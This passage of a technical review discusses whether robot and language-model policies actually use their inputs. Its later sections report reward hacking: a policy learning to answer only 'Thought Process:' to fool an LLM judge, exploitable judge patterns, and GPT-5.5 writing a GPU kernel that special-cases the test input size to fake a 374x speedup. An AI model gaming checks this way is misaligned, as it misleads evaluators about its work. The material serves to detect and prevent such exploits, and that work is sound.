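X-VLA's results show why the choice of suite matters. It scored 99.2% on the Object suite with or without the 32 neutral words that Ide and colleagues added, but a model that ignored the instruction could have done the same. The Goal suite gives much better evidence of robustness. X-VLA succeeded 98.2% of the time there with eight extra words and also switched tasks when told to, so it must be using the instruction and ignoring the irrelevant part.

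### Equal scores until the objects move

A model that uses its instructions well can still make poor use of its cameras. Ide and colleagues moved the target item in the Object tasks by 4 to 12 centimetres. To avoid impossible positions, they kept only the 27 of 50 placements where another model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time.

| Model | Actions between observations | Standard positions | Moved objects |
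|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 10 | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| X-VLA | 30 (its default) | 99.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5 | 10 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| π0.5 | 50 (its default) | 85.7% | 40.2% |

When the two models take ten actions between observations, their scores are almost equal with objects in the standard positions but differ by 67 points when the objects are moved. Choosing placements where VLA-JEPA succeeds might have favoured models that resemble it, but using any other reference model that kept at least three tasks still gave a gap of between 59.5 and 71.0 points.

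The second column of the table matters because a VLA model usually predicts several movements at a time and carries them out before using the cameras again. LIBERO runs at 20 actions per second, so π0.5's default of 50 actions means 2.5 seconds of open-loop movement. Using the cameras five times as often raised π0.5's success on moved objects from 40.2% to 89.5%. An evaluator who tested only the default setting could have concluded that the model ignores camera images, when it rarely received new ones. More frequent observations made almost no difference to X-VLA, so its weakness must have another cause.

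π0.5 also has limits. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target further and found that its success was about 91% at 7 centimetres, 60% at 14 centimetres and zero at 35 centimetres, though some of the tasks were impossible at the longest distance.

Extra training can make a model use its cameras less well without affecting its standard score. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one Object task, using 200 demonstrations that all began from standard positions. The model still succeeded every time from those positions, but its success on moved objects fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Training on the benchmark's own human demonstrations did much less harm, with an average loss of 6.6 points across the ten tasks.

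### Tracing the instruction inside the model

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for the instruction's influence inside the networks of π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recorded Long demonstrations.

The researchers used activation patching. They ran the model once with the original instruction and once with an altered one, then repeated the altered run with one layer's internal values copied from the original run. If this changed how closely the predicted movement matched the demonstration, that layer was carrying information that depended on the instruction. Repeating this for every layer is slow, so they estimated most of the effects with a faster approximation called attribution patching.

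Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "right" instead of "left". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. GR00T N1.7 reacted about as much to an absent object as to a harmless synonym. This fits the case of the robot that grasped soup when told to fetch salad dressing, and suggests that the models partly infer the object from the scene.

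The study can show that an instruction influenced the movement but not that the model understood it, because it compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never let the robot act. The approximation also worked well for only one of the models. Its correlation with exact patching was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.09 for π0.5, and for reversed directions in π0.5 the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Exact patching found larger effects for most layers of π0.5, so the approximation may understate how much the instruction affects that model.

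In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked the connections through which the instruction influences π0.5's movements, then let the robot act for 200 episodes per suite.

| Suite | π0.5, normal | π0.5, language blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 96.0% | 10.5% |
| Object | 99.5% | 46.0% |
| Spatial | 98.5% | 70.5% |
| Long | 93.5% | 71.5% |

The Goal score is almost exactly what a robot would get by guessing which of the ten tasks was wanted. On Spatial and Long, π0.5 can usually work out the task from the scene. The Object score is harder to interpret, because blocking connections can damage a network in ways unrelated to the missing information. For example, blocking only the connections between words and images reduced success on Long to zero, but success was far higher when the instruction was also blocked from reaching the movements directly.

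For the same reason, the OpenVLA results support only limited conclusions. OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero on all four suites when Shi and colleagues blocked its text, but they blocked the whole prompt, including the fixed wording around the instruction. OpenVLA may need that wording to function at all.

They also edited the instructions in some Long tasks to name a different object. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" reduced success from 75% to 30%, while other edits had little effect. So π0.5 doesn't need the instruction for most Long tasks, but it doesn't always ignore it.

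### How one team checked its own robustness claim

Singh and Kanjilal built RageVLA to cope with moved objects. It scored 94% on the LIBERO-PRO Object tasks in which objects swap positions, while π0.5 scored 17%. But RageVLA might have achieved its score by memorising enough movements to cover the test layouts.

RageVLA has a separate component that lists the objects it detects and their positions, so the researchers could change the list without changing the camera images. They ran 200 Object episodes in each condition.

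| List of objects given to the policy | Original layout | Items swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Removed | 96.5% | 69% |
| Positions shuffled between objects | 21.5% | 3% |

Removing the list had no effect in the original layout. RageVLA can fall back on its other inputs, partly because the researchers randomly withheld inputs during training. Shuffling the listed positions showed that the policy follows the list when it has one, because a policy replaying memorised movements should still have succeeded in the original layout.

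This is good evidence that RageVLA acts on the positions it detects, and more developers should run similar tests. The test also shows that a faulty detector could mislead the robot even when the cameras show the object in the right place.

The check provides little evidence about whether a robot follows instructions. When Singh and Kanjilal made sure that the new instruction reached the robot, RageVLA completed 96% of the changed Object tasks but only 20% of the changed Goal tasks. In the re-evaluation, π0.5 completed 22% of the same Goal tasks, so RageVLA has no clear advantage on the tasks where the instruction matters most.

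### Which models ignore their instructions

| Model | Suite | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | A blank instruction changed little, and the robot did the old task when given a new one | Ignores the instruction |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | Success was only 53.2% with reworded instructions | Probably uses it, but nobody has published a clear test |
| π0.5 | Goal | It completed 86.4% of newly named tasks, and 10.5% with language blocked | Uses it |
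| π0.5 | Spatial and Long | It succeeded about 70% of the time with language blocked | Can often do without it |
| X-VLA, VLA-JEPA and MolmoAct2 | Goal | They switched tasks and tolerated extra words | Use it and are robust to irrelevant text |
| SmolVLA and SmolVLA-LP | Goal | They switched tasks but failed after two extra words | Use it, but are fragile |

The biggest remaining dispute is how far the OpenVLA-OFT result generalises. Wulff and Cangelosi cite a conclusion by Bryce Grant and colleagues that VLA models are effectively vision-only after training on a particular set of tasks. The Goal results contradict this as a general claim, because eight such models changed their behaviour when the instruction changed. The conclusion may still hold for tasks that a model can identify from the scene alone.

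Ide and colleagues couldn't include OpenVLA-OFT in their Goal test because the model runs only with its own evaluation code. Running it on Goal with another task's instruction would take about 500 simulated episodes and would show whether it ignores language in general or only where language is redundant. Every model on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard also needs to be rerun, with a check that the instructions reach it.

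None of these instruction tests used a physical robot. A real kitchen is more like Goal than Object, since a person could ask for dozens of different tasks at the same counter. A model that learned to infer its task from the scene would probably fail there, even if it handled reworded instructions well in the simulator.

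## Measuring how much of the input reaches the output

A simulator can check whether a robot did the task it was told to do. The reasoning that a language-model agent writes before each move is harder to check, because there is no single correct version to compare it with. Information theory offers a way to measure how much an output depends on the input without a correct answer, based on how much the output reveals about the input.

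### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty of an outcome, in bits. If outcome y has probability p(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the original parcel stream, the correct chute has an entropy of 0.72 bits, less than a coin flip because the correct chute is usually the left one.

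The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when Y has the same distribution for every X that occurs. If X is the observation and Y is the action, this means the policy is constant over the observations that occur, though it may respond to others. For example, a robot that reacts only to a label nobody prints would also score zero.

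With a clean camera, the label reader sends 77% of parcels left, so its choice has an entropy of 0.78 bits. It misreads 5% of labels, so 0.29 bits of uncertainty about its choice remain even for someone who knows the correct chute. The mutual information between the correct chute and the chosen one is the difference, 0.49 bits.

| Robot, 80% belong left | Accuracy | Entropy of its choice | Entropy left, given the correct chute | Mutual information |
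|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, clean camera | 95% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Reader, mild blur | 85% | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Reader, heavy blur | 70% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Reader wired backwards, clean camera | 5% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Picks left at random 80% of the time | 68% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| "Always left" | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information measures how much a robot's choice reveals about the correct chute, not how often the choice is right. The backwards robot therefore gets the same 0.49 bits as the working one. Under heavy blur, the reader's choice still carries 0.08 bits, although the label is too unreliable to change the best decision.

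The result also depends on which input the tester measures. If the photograph fully determines the reader's choice, that choice carries 0.78 bits of information about clean photographs and 0.96 bits about heavily blurred ones. The robot depends more on the blurred photographs, but most of the information it gets from them is noise.

### Template collapse

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, used mutual information to study language-model agents during reinforcement learning. The agents write out some reasoning before each action. Let X be everything in the agent's context at that moment, including the task and the earlier turns, and let Z be the reasoning it writes next. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives

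H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The total variety in the reasoning, H(Z), is the variety that tracks the problem, I(X;Z), plus the variety between attempts at the same problem, H(Z|X). Researchers often monitor training with entropy measures that reflect only H(Z|X). H(Z|X) can stay high while I(X;Z) falls to zero, for example if an agent gives the same advice about planning ahead for every puzzle but words it differently each time. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. It is one of four regimes, each with a counterpart in the depot.

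| Regime | H(Z\|X) | I(X;Z) | Depot counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High | Reads labels perfectly and picks at random between two equivalent chutes on the correct side |
| Template collapse | High | Low | Picks left at random 80% of the time |
| Compressed reasoning | Low | High | Reads labels perfectly and has one chute per side |
| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low | "Always left" |

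An entropy monitor would catch low-entropy collapse, where the agent settles on one fixed answer, but not template collapse. It could also falsely flag compressed reasoning, since entropy naturally falls as an agent becomes more confident.

Z excludes the action. An agent whose reasoning has collapsed into a template might still base its moves on the puzzle, so low mutual information here doesn't prove that the agent's behaviour is independent of its input.

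*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) applies the term to an agent that ignores a single input, the past experience it retrieves from a memory bank. In a puzzle with an enormous number of positions, the retrieved experience rarely matches the current position, so the agent learns to ignore it. The relevant quantity is how much information the experience adds beyond what the current position already provides.

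### Scoring each trace against every prompt

Nobody can calculate I(X;Z) exactly for long texts, because there are far too many possible texts. Wang and colleagues estimate it by checking whether the model can match each piece of reasoning, called a trace, to the prompt that produced it:

1. Take P prompts and sample G traces for each.
2. Feed each trace back through the model under every prompt in the batch, and record the log-probability of the trace under each one. In the main runs, with 8 prompts and 16 traces per prompt, this makes 1,024 scores.
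3. Take the trace's score under its own prompt. This is the matched score.
4. Average the trace's probability over all P prompts and take the logarithm. This is the marginal score, an estimate of how likely the trace is for someone who doesn't know the prompt.
5. Divide both scores by the length of the trace, subtract the marginal from the matched score, and average over all traces.

Suppose a batch has two prompts, and a trace written for the first has probability 0.008 under that prompt and 0.002 under the second. The average is 0.005, so the difference before dividing by length is log₂(0.008/0.005), or 0.68 bits. If the trace were equally likely under both prompts, the difference would be zero.

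Retrieval accuracy is a simpler measure computed from the same scores. It is the share of traces that are more probable under their own prompt than under any other. Under complete template collapse, it falls to chance, which is 1/P for P prompts, or 1.56% with 64 prompts and 12.5% with the 8 prompts of the main runs.

The method doesn't require a second model or correct answers. Testers who only want to know whether performance depends on an input can use input ablation, which takes less work.

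### How well the measure tracks performance

Wang and colleagues trained agents based mainly on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for up to 400 rounds. Without their remedy, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the output's format didn't reveal the problem either, since some runs had nearly perfect formatting but low mutual information.

Across runs with different training settings, the rank correlation with final performance was +0.39 for the best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. Entropy was therefore a poor guide to performance, and if anything, higher entropy went with slightly worse performance. The +0.39 correlation is modest, accounting for about 15% of the variation in rank. Some of it may come from the remedy, since its strength was one of the settings that varied and it tended to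 raise both mutual information and performance.

*MIRL* (2026) found much higher correlations, from 0.71 to 0.94, in vision-language models on six benchmarks. It grouped answers by how much information the model's description carried about the image, then measured accuracy in each group. On the MathVista benchmark, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest group to 80% in the highest. The study excluded questions that the model could answer without the image, so easy questions alone don't explain the result. However, these correlations aren't comparable with the +0.39, because averaging within groups removes much of the noise.

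### When all attempts earn the same reward

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts where every attempt earns about the same reward. The training algorithm makes an attempt more likely if it earned more than expected for that prompt, and less likely if it earned less. If all the attempts earn the same, there is nothing to learn from comparing them. They prove that

size of the task update ≤ √(variance of reward within the prompt) × a factor that depends on the policy

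If success earns 1 point and failure earns 0, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 when 8 of 16 attempts succeed, 0.24 when 15 succeed, and zero when all 16 succeed.

Most training also includes regularisation, extra terms that don't depend on the reward. One penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and another encourages varied output. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task part of the update grew with the variance, but the regularisation part stayed the same. Regularisation therefore made up most of what looked like a useful update on prompts where the reward hardly varied.

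The bonus for variety could reduce dependence on the input. By the identity above, the change in I(X;Z) equals the change in H(Z) minus the change in H(Z|X), so mutual information falls if the bonus adds more variety within each prompt than it adds overall.

The researchers tested the role of reward variance by training four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each agent learned from only a quarter of the prompts at each step.

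| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Mutual-information measure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This is good evidence that reward variance matters, but the case against regularisation is weaker. The paper also proves that a policy staying close enough to its starting point keeps roughly its initial mutual information, so a penalty for moving away from that point should help preserve dependence on the input. In another comparison, runs that used either kind of regularisation as an intervention kept their mutual information, while the run without any intervention lost it. Random noise in the updates, also part of the paper's explanation, may be more important.

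### Training only on prompts with varied rewards

The remedy, SNR-Aware Filtering, ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. In one Sokoban experiment, this kept an average of 3.2 out of 8 prompts. The table shows the highest success rate during training, with and without filtering. FrozenLake is a navigation task on slippery ice, MetaMathQA is a set of maths questions, and Countdown is a task of finding a calculation that reaches a target number.

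| Model | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 24.4% → 43.2% | 84.6% → 84.4% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 99.2% → 98.0% |

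Across 40 combinations of model, algorithm and task, filtering raised the best success rate in 30 and lowered it in 8. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise. For example, the unfiltered 3B model scored 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% on Sokoban in different experiments with apparently the same setup. The large gains on Sokoban are more convincing. Filtering also made each training step 26% to 41% faster in one set of runs.

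Filtering works badly when reward variance is a poor guide to how much the policy can learn from a prompt. In FrozenLake, its advantage disappeared when at least 80% of movement was random, because luck then caused most of the differences in reward. Filtering can also fail when all prompts have similar variance, since it then discards useful data more or less at random.

Some of these experiments also show that higher mutual information doesn't always come with higher success. In Sokoban runs comparing filtering methods on the 3B model, the run with the highest success rate, 45%, had a retrieval accuracy of only 36%. Filtering by response length instead of reward variance gave 91% retrieval accuracy but 16% success, so an agent can write reasoning specific to each puzzle and still solve few of them.

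### Charging a policy for information

Other researchers reduce mutual information on purpose. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) argues that a policy that uses fewer bits from its observations is harmed less when they are corrupted. For example, a lane-keeping system may receive millions of bits from its camera but needs only a few to locate the car in its lane.

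Their method, RPC, compresses each observation into a short code. It also learns to predict the next code from the current code and action, and charges the policy only for what the prediction missed:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (bits in the new code that the model did not predict)

The policy can use fewer bits by ignoring details, predicting better, or staying in situations that are easy to predict. In a driving simulator, the compressed policies overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front. They used more bits when another car came within 15 metres. The policy avoids situations in which it would need precise observations, which is a different way of becoming robust from being insensitive to its inputs.

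When limited to 0.3 bits per observation, RPC scored 3,562 on a simulated walking task, compared with 1,978 for the best alternative compression method. All the methods did about equally well with every observation available, but when the researchers randomly removed some, RPC kept more of its reward than the alternatives. Compressed policies also performed better with heavier bodies, lower friction and adversarial changes to their observations.

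A policy that uses zero bits behaves identically with and without its observations. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a bound for policies that use a few:

open-loop reward ≥ reward with observations − R_max × √(C/2)

C is the information budget for the whole episode, and R_max is the highest possible reward. Once C reaches 2, the bound allows a loss of the entire reward, so it gives a useful guarantee only for policies that are nearly open-loop.

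A large enough penalty per bit can produce a constant policy. Suppose the depot penalizes its robot for each bit taken from a clean photograph, and the robot may follow only some of its readings. The resulting policies are the best ones for the original stream.

| Price per bit | Share of "right" readings followed | Accuracy | Bits taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 0.78 |
| 10 points | 96% | 94% | 0.71 |
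| 20 points | 63% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Above about 33 points | 0% | 80% | 0 |

The stability penalty described earlier switched the best policy abruptly from reading every label to reading none. A penalty on bits changes the best policy gradually, so a designer who tracks the number of bits gets some warning. In the half-and-half stream, no finite penalty on bits makes a constant policy the best one, although a very high penalty brings the best policy close to constant.

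Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main limitation is that policies which use few bits often earn less reward on the training task. *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints* (2025) instead limits how badly the policy may perform and minimises the information it uses within those limits. As with the reward tolerance described earlier, the limits must require better performance than the blind baseline to exclude policies that ignore their observations.

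### Sampling, long outputs and the wrong feature

Mutual information depends on the inputs the tester samples. The same clean-camera reader scores 0.71 bits on the half-and-half stream, 0.49 on the original and 0.04 if 99% of parcels belong on the left. Cross-scoring also depends on the sample. A batch of nearly identical puzzles would lower retrieval accuracy even for an agent that read each one carefully, while a batch that mixed puzzles with shopping tasks would raise it for an agent that noticed only the type of task.

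Large amounts of information are also hard to measure. A trace's own prompt is always part of the batch average, so the estimate for a whole trace can't exceed log₂ P, which is 3 bits with 8 prompts and only 6 bits with 64. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes the same ceiling for a related estimator popular in image research. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any reliable lower bound that makes no assumptions about the data needs a sample that grows exponentially with the size of the bound. These limits matter little for detecting collapse, where the true value is near zero, but they make comparisons unreliable when both policies depend strongly on their inputs.

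Retrieval accuracy can overstate how much a long output depends on its input. If each word of a 500-word trace is 1% more likely under its own prompt than under another, the whole trace is about 145 times more likely (1.01⁵⁰⁰). Retrieval could then be almost perfect even though nearly all of the text is a template. The length-adjusted measure would show how weak the dependence is.

Neither version shows whether the policy uses the right part of the input. A parcel robot that sorted by box colour could use a full bit of information from each photograph even if colour had no relation to the correct chute. An agent that copied out the puzzle and then added the same boilerplate every time would have excellent retrieval accuracy. To expose this agent with a change test, the tester would move a box in the puzzle so that a different move became correct, then check whether the agent's move changed.

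## Checking whether the reward or the tests pay for ignoring inputs

Change tests and mutual information require a trained policy, but a developer can examine the reward or the test suite before training by looking for answers that score well without using the input. Such answers exist when a judge accepts something that isn't an answer, when the correct answer barely varies with the input, or when the tests cover too narrow a range of inputs. These faults need different fixes, and some answers that ignore the input are correct.

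### A judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

Language-model judges can supply training rewards as well as benchmark scores. The judge receives the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and outputs "yes" or "no", which becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). For 94% of 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:", and nearly all its other responses were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." None of these contained a solution, but the judge marked about 90% of them as correct. The model would have earned more reward by answering honestly only if it had got more than 90%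 of the questions right.

The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, using five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in four languages. The false-positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge accepts.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
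| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case matters more than the average, because a policy in training needs to find only one response that works.

The larger judges may have been ignoring one of their inputs, the response. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead. When the researchers withheld the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on grade-school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts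 was not a reliable defence. On the same maths questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of the researchers' fix. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it incorrect. They added these examples to the 160,000 that an earlier team had used to train a judge. Most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B came from the original 160,000, but the new examples cut the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. The retrained judge agreed with human graders about as well as before, so it had not simply learned to mark every response incorrect. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new examples, though several were similar kinds of openers.

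### Which loophole training finds first

A judge's flaw has no effect on training unless the policy stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it:

exposure = responses per training step × share that follow the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern

Suppose each step uses 256 responses, as theirs did. If 2% of the responses are a lone "{" and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces only 0.3% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The policy should learn to produce the "{" first, although the judge accepts the other pattern at a higher rate.

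They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was learning maths from seven different judges. Without seeding, the model almost never produced the 14 patterns they were studying (19 times in 174,760 responses), and it exploited nothing in three runs. They therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the model to produce them at various rates before the main training, and it then exploited a pattern in 12 of 33 runs. Exposure, calculated before training, correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in all 12, compared with six for the false-positive rate alone and two for the policy's habits alone. In six further runs, they seeded only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures, and exposure was right in all six.

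All the exploitation happened on hard prompts. The training algorithm compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a reward has more effect when most of the others fail. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard prompts and more than 60% on easy ones. Training therefore reinforced an accepted trick about 2.6 times as strongly on hard prompts as on easy ones.

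Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern that had won an earlier run, the policy exploited another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. The experiments also cover only one small model, with patterns the researchers planted. A larger model might invent patterns that nobody thought to measure.

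Newer judges still need this kind of test. Of two Qwen models released in 2026, one accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while the other accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%. Judges that grade ordinary answers accurately need testing too. One with 97.9% accuracy on such answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard prompts.

Judges can also teach a policy to ignore part of a question by rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. It had to read enough of each question to recognise the category, but then it nearly always abstained, regardless of the rest of the question. Its overall accuracy and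 abstention rate didn't reveal the problem.

### GPU tasks with a constant answer

Only a faulty judge would accept "Thought Process:", but on some programming tasks even a perfect checker would accept a program that ignores its input.

KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark, gives a model a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The model has to write a faster GPU program, called a kernel, that produces the same output. The checker runs both programs on random numbers and compares the results. In February 2025, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, reported that quality filters had removed 45 of the 250 tasks in the first three levels. METR removed tasks whose outputs were all close to zero, were nearly uniform, or barely changed with new random inputs. A program could pass many of these by returning a stored output.

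One of METR's examples is mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The n shares sum to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. For the list (0, 1, 2), the shares are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, with a mean of 1/3. Negating the list reverses the shares, and the mean is still 1/3.

A program that returns 1/n only has to count the numbers, not read them. 1/n is the right answer for every list of ordinary finite numbers, so no distribution shift among such lists can make the program fail. Reading the numbers would never help, whereas a blurred parcel label becomes useful again once someone cleans the lens. The program is also a correct solution, because the task is to produce the same output as the reference in less time, and a good programmer would make the same simplification. The mistake is using the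 task to measure skill at writing GPU code.

Another of METR's examples, relu(x − 2), only looks similar. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if every test input is between 0 and 1, the output is always zero. A program that always returns zero passes these tests, but test inputs above 2 would show that it is wrong. For x = 3, for example, the answer is 1.

The average of many random inputs can also be nearly constant. The mean of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so a program that always returns 0.5 will pass any check that allows an error of 0.01. METR fixed some tasks of this kind by varying the spread of the inputs.

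Benchmark designers disagree about how many such tasks to remove. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which puts METR's removals at 43, repaired most of the flagged tasks and replaced one only if no repair was possible. It kept some odd-looking operations because real neural networks use them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, excluded just three of the 250. They ran each reference program with three random seeds on four kinds of input, and flagged it only if its output stayed the same across seeds for every kind. They then confirmed by algebra that all three programs always return zero:

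- One takes the largest value in each row, which leaves a single number, then subtracts the mean of that single number.
- One replaces every positive number with zero, then replaces every negative number with zero.
- One shifts groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, then takes the overall average.

GPT-5.5 detected all three and returned zeros, for reported speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. KernelBench-Verified averages speedups with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n results. Those three results would have raised GPT-5.5's average over 100 tasks by about 14%, compared with a speedup of 1 on each of the three.

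The choice of tasks can matter even more for a system that optimizes heavily for speed. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that their system's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes.

### When zero is close enough

A checker that allows too large an error can also accept a wrong constant answer. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that a program returning only zeros passes 4 of the first 60 KernelBench tasks at low numerical precision, where the checker allows errors of up to 0.01. One of these tasks applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025, some 4,000 times smaller than the permitted error.

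Two kernels in their results passed this task with wrong answers. One split each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. The researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of the output. Its reported speedup of 283 times made them suspicious because no GPU could do the work that fast.

Their remedy is to divide the size of the error by the size of the correct output:

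relative error = size of (output − correct output) / size of correct output

A program that returns zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct numbers are, so it fails the new limit of 0.02. This check doesn't work where the correct output is zero, but those tasks need replacing anyway.

### Returning the input unchanged

The best-known shortcut in KernelBench-Verified exploited the choice of test inputs. The task was to apply ReLU to a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the test generator produced only numbers from 0 to 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the table unchanged if it had exactly these dimensions and ran a proper ReLU kernel otherwise. The reported speedup was 374 times, the highest in the study.

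This program's output matches its input exactly, so it would score as highly dependent on the input under measures such as mutual information. But it ignores whether each number is positive or negative, which is the only check ReLU requires.

Testing tables of other sizes would not have caught the program, because it would have switched to the proper kernel for those sizes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore keep the dimensions fixed and change the values, requiring a program to be correct on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. These are change tests, since the checker recalculates the correct output each time. The next table shows these tests applied to the programs discussed above, with original inputs between 0 and 1.

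| Task | Program's answer | Original | × 3 | × 0.01 | × −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean(softmax(x)) | 1/n | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| relu(x − 2) | Zeros | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mean of a million numbers | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| relu(x) | The input, unchanged | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

No single change catches all three wrong programs. In the study, negation caught the most failures. The other two changes mainly exposed numerical mistakes, such as a formula that loses precision when numbers are large.

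The hidden tests also miss some shortcuts. The researchers had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after those tests, then checked by hand the six that both models had flagged. They judged four to be real shortcuts. In one, Kimi K2.6's kernel had to calculate an average loss over a table of 32,768 by 32,768 random predictions, but it matched the labels to rows instead of columns. With that many random numbers, the wrong average is almost the same as the right one on all four kinds of input. A small table with an obvious pattern in its columns would have exposed the mistake.

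Another of the four is less clearly a shortcut. GPT-5.5 wrote a running product that stops once the product reaches zero and fills the remaining entries with zeros. This is correct for all finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero. It differs from the reference only if an infinite or undefined value appears later in the row. But the test inputs make the program look faster than it would be on numbers whose product never reaches zero.

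### How much of the lost speedup came from shortcuts

GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the original KernelBench rules to 0.88 under the new ones, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Shortcuts can't be blamed for the whole drop, because KernelBench-Verified also changed the timing baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode called TF32 that speeds up matrix multiplication with a small loss of precision. The original benchmark timed PyTorch with this mode off, so a kernel could appear fast just by using it. KernelBench-Verified turns it on for PyTorch as well.

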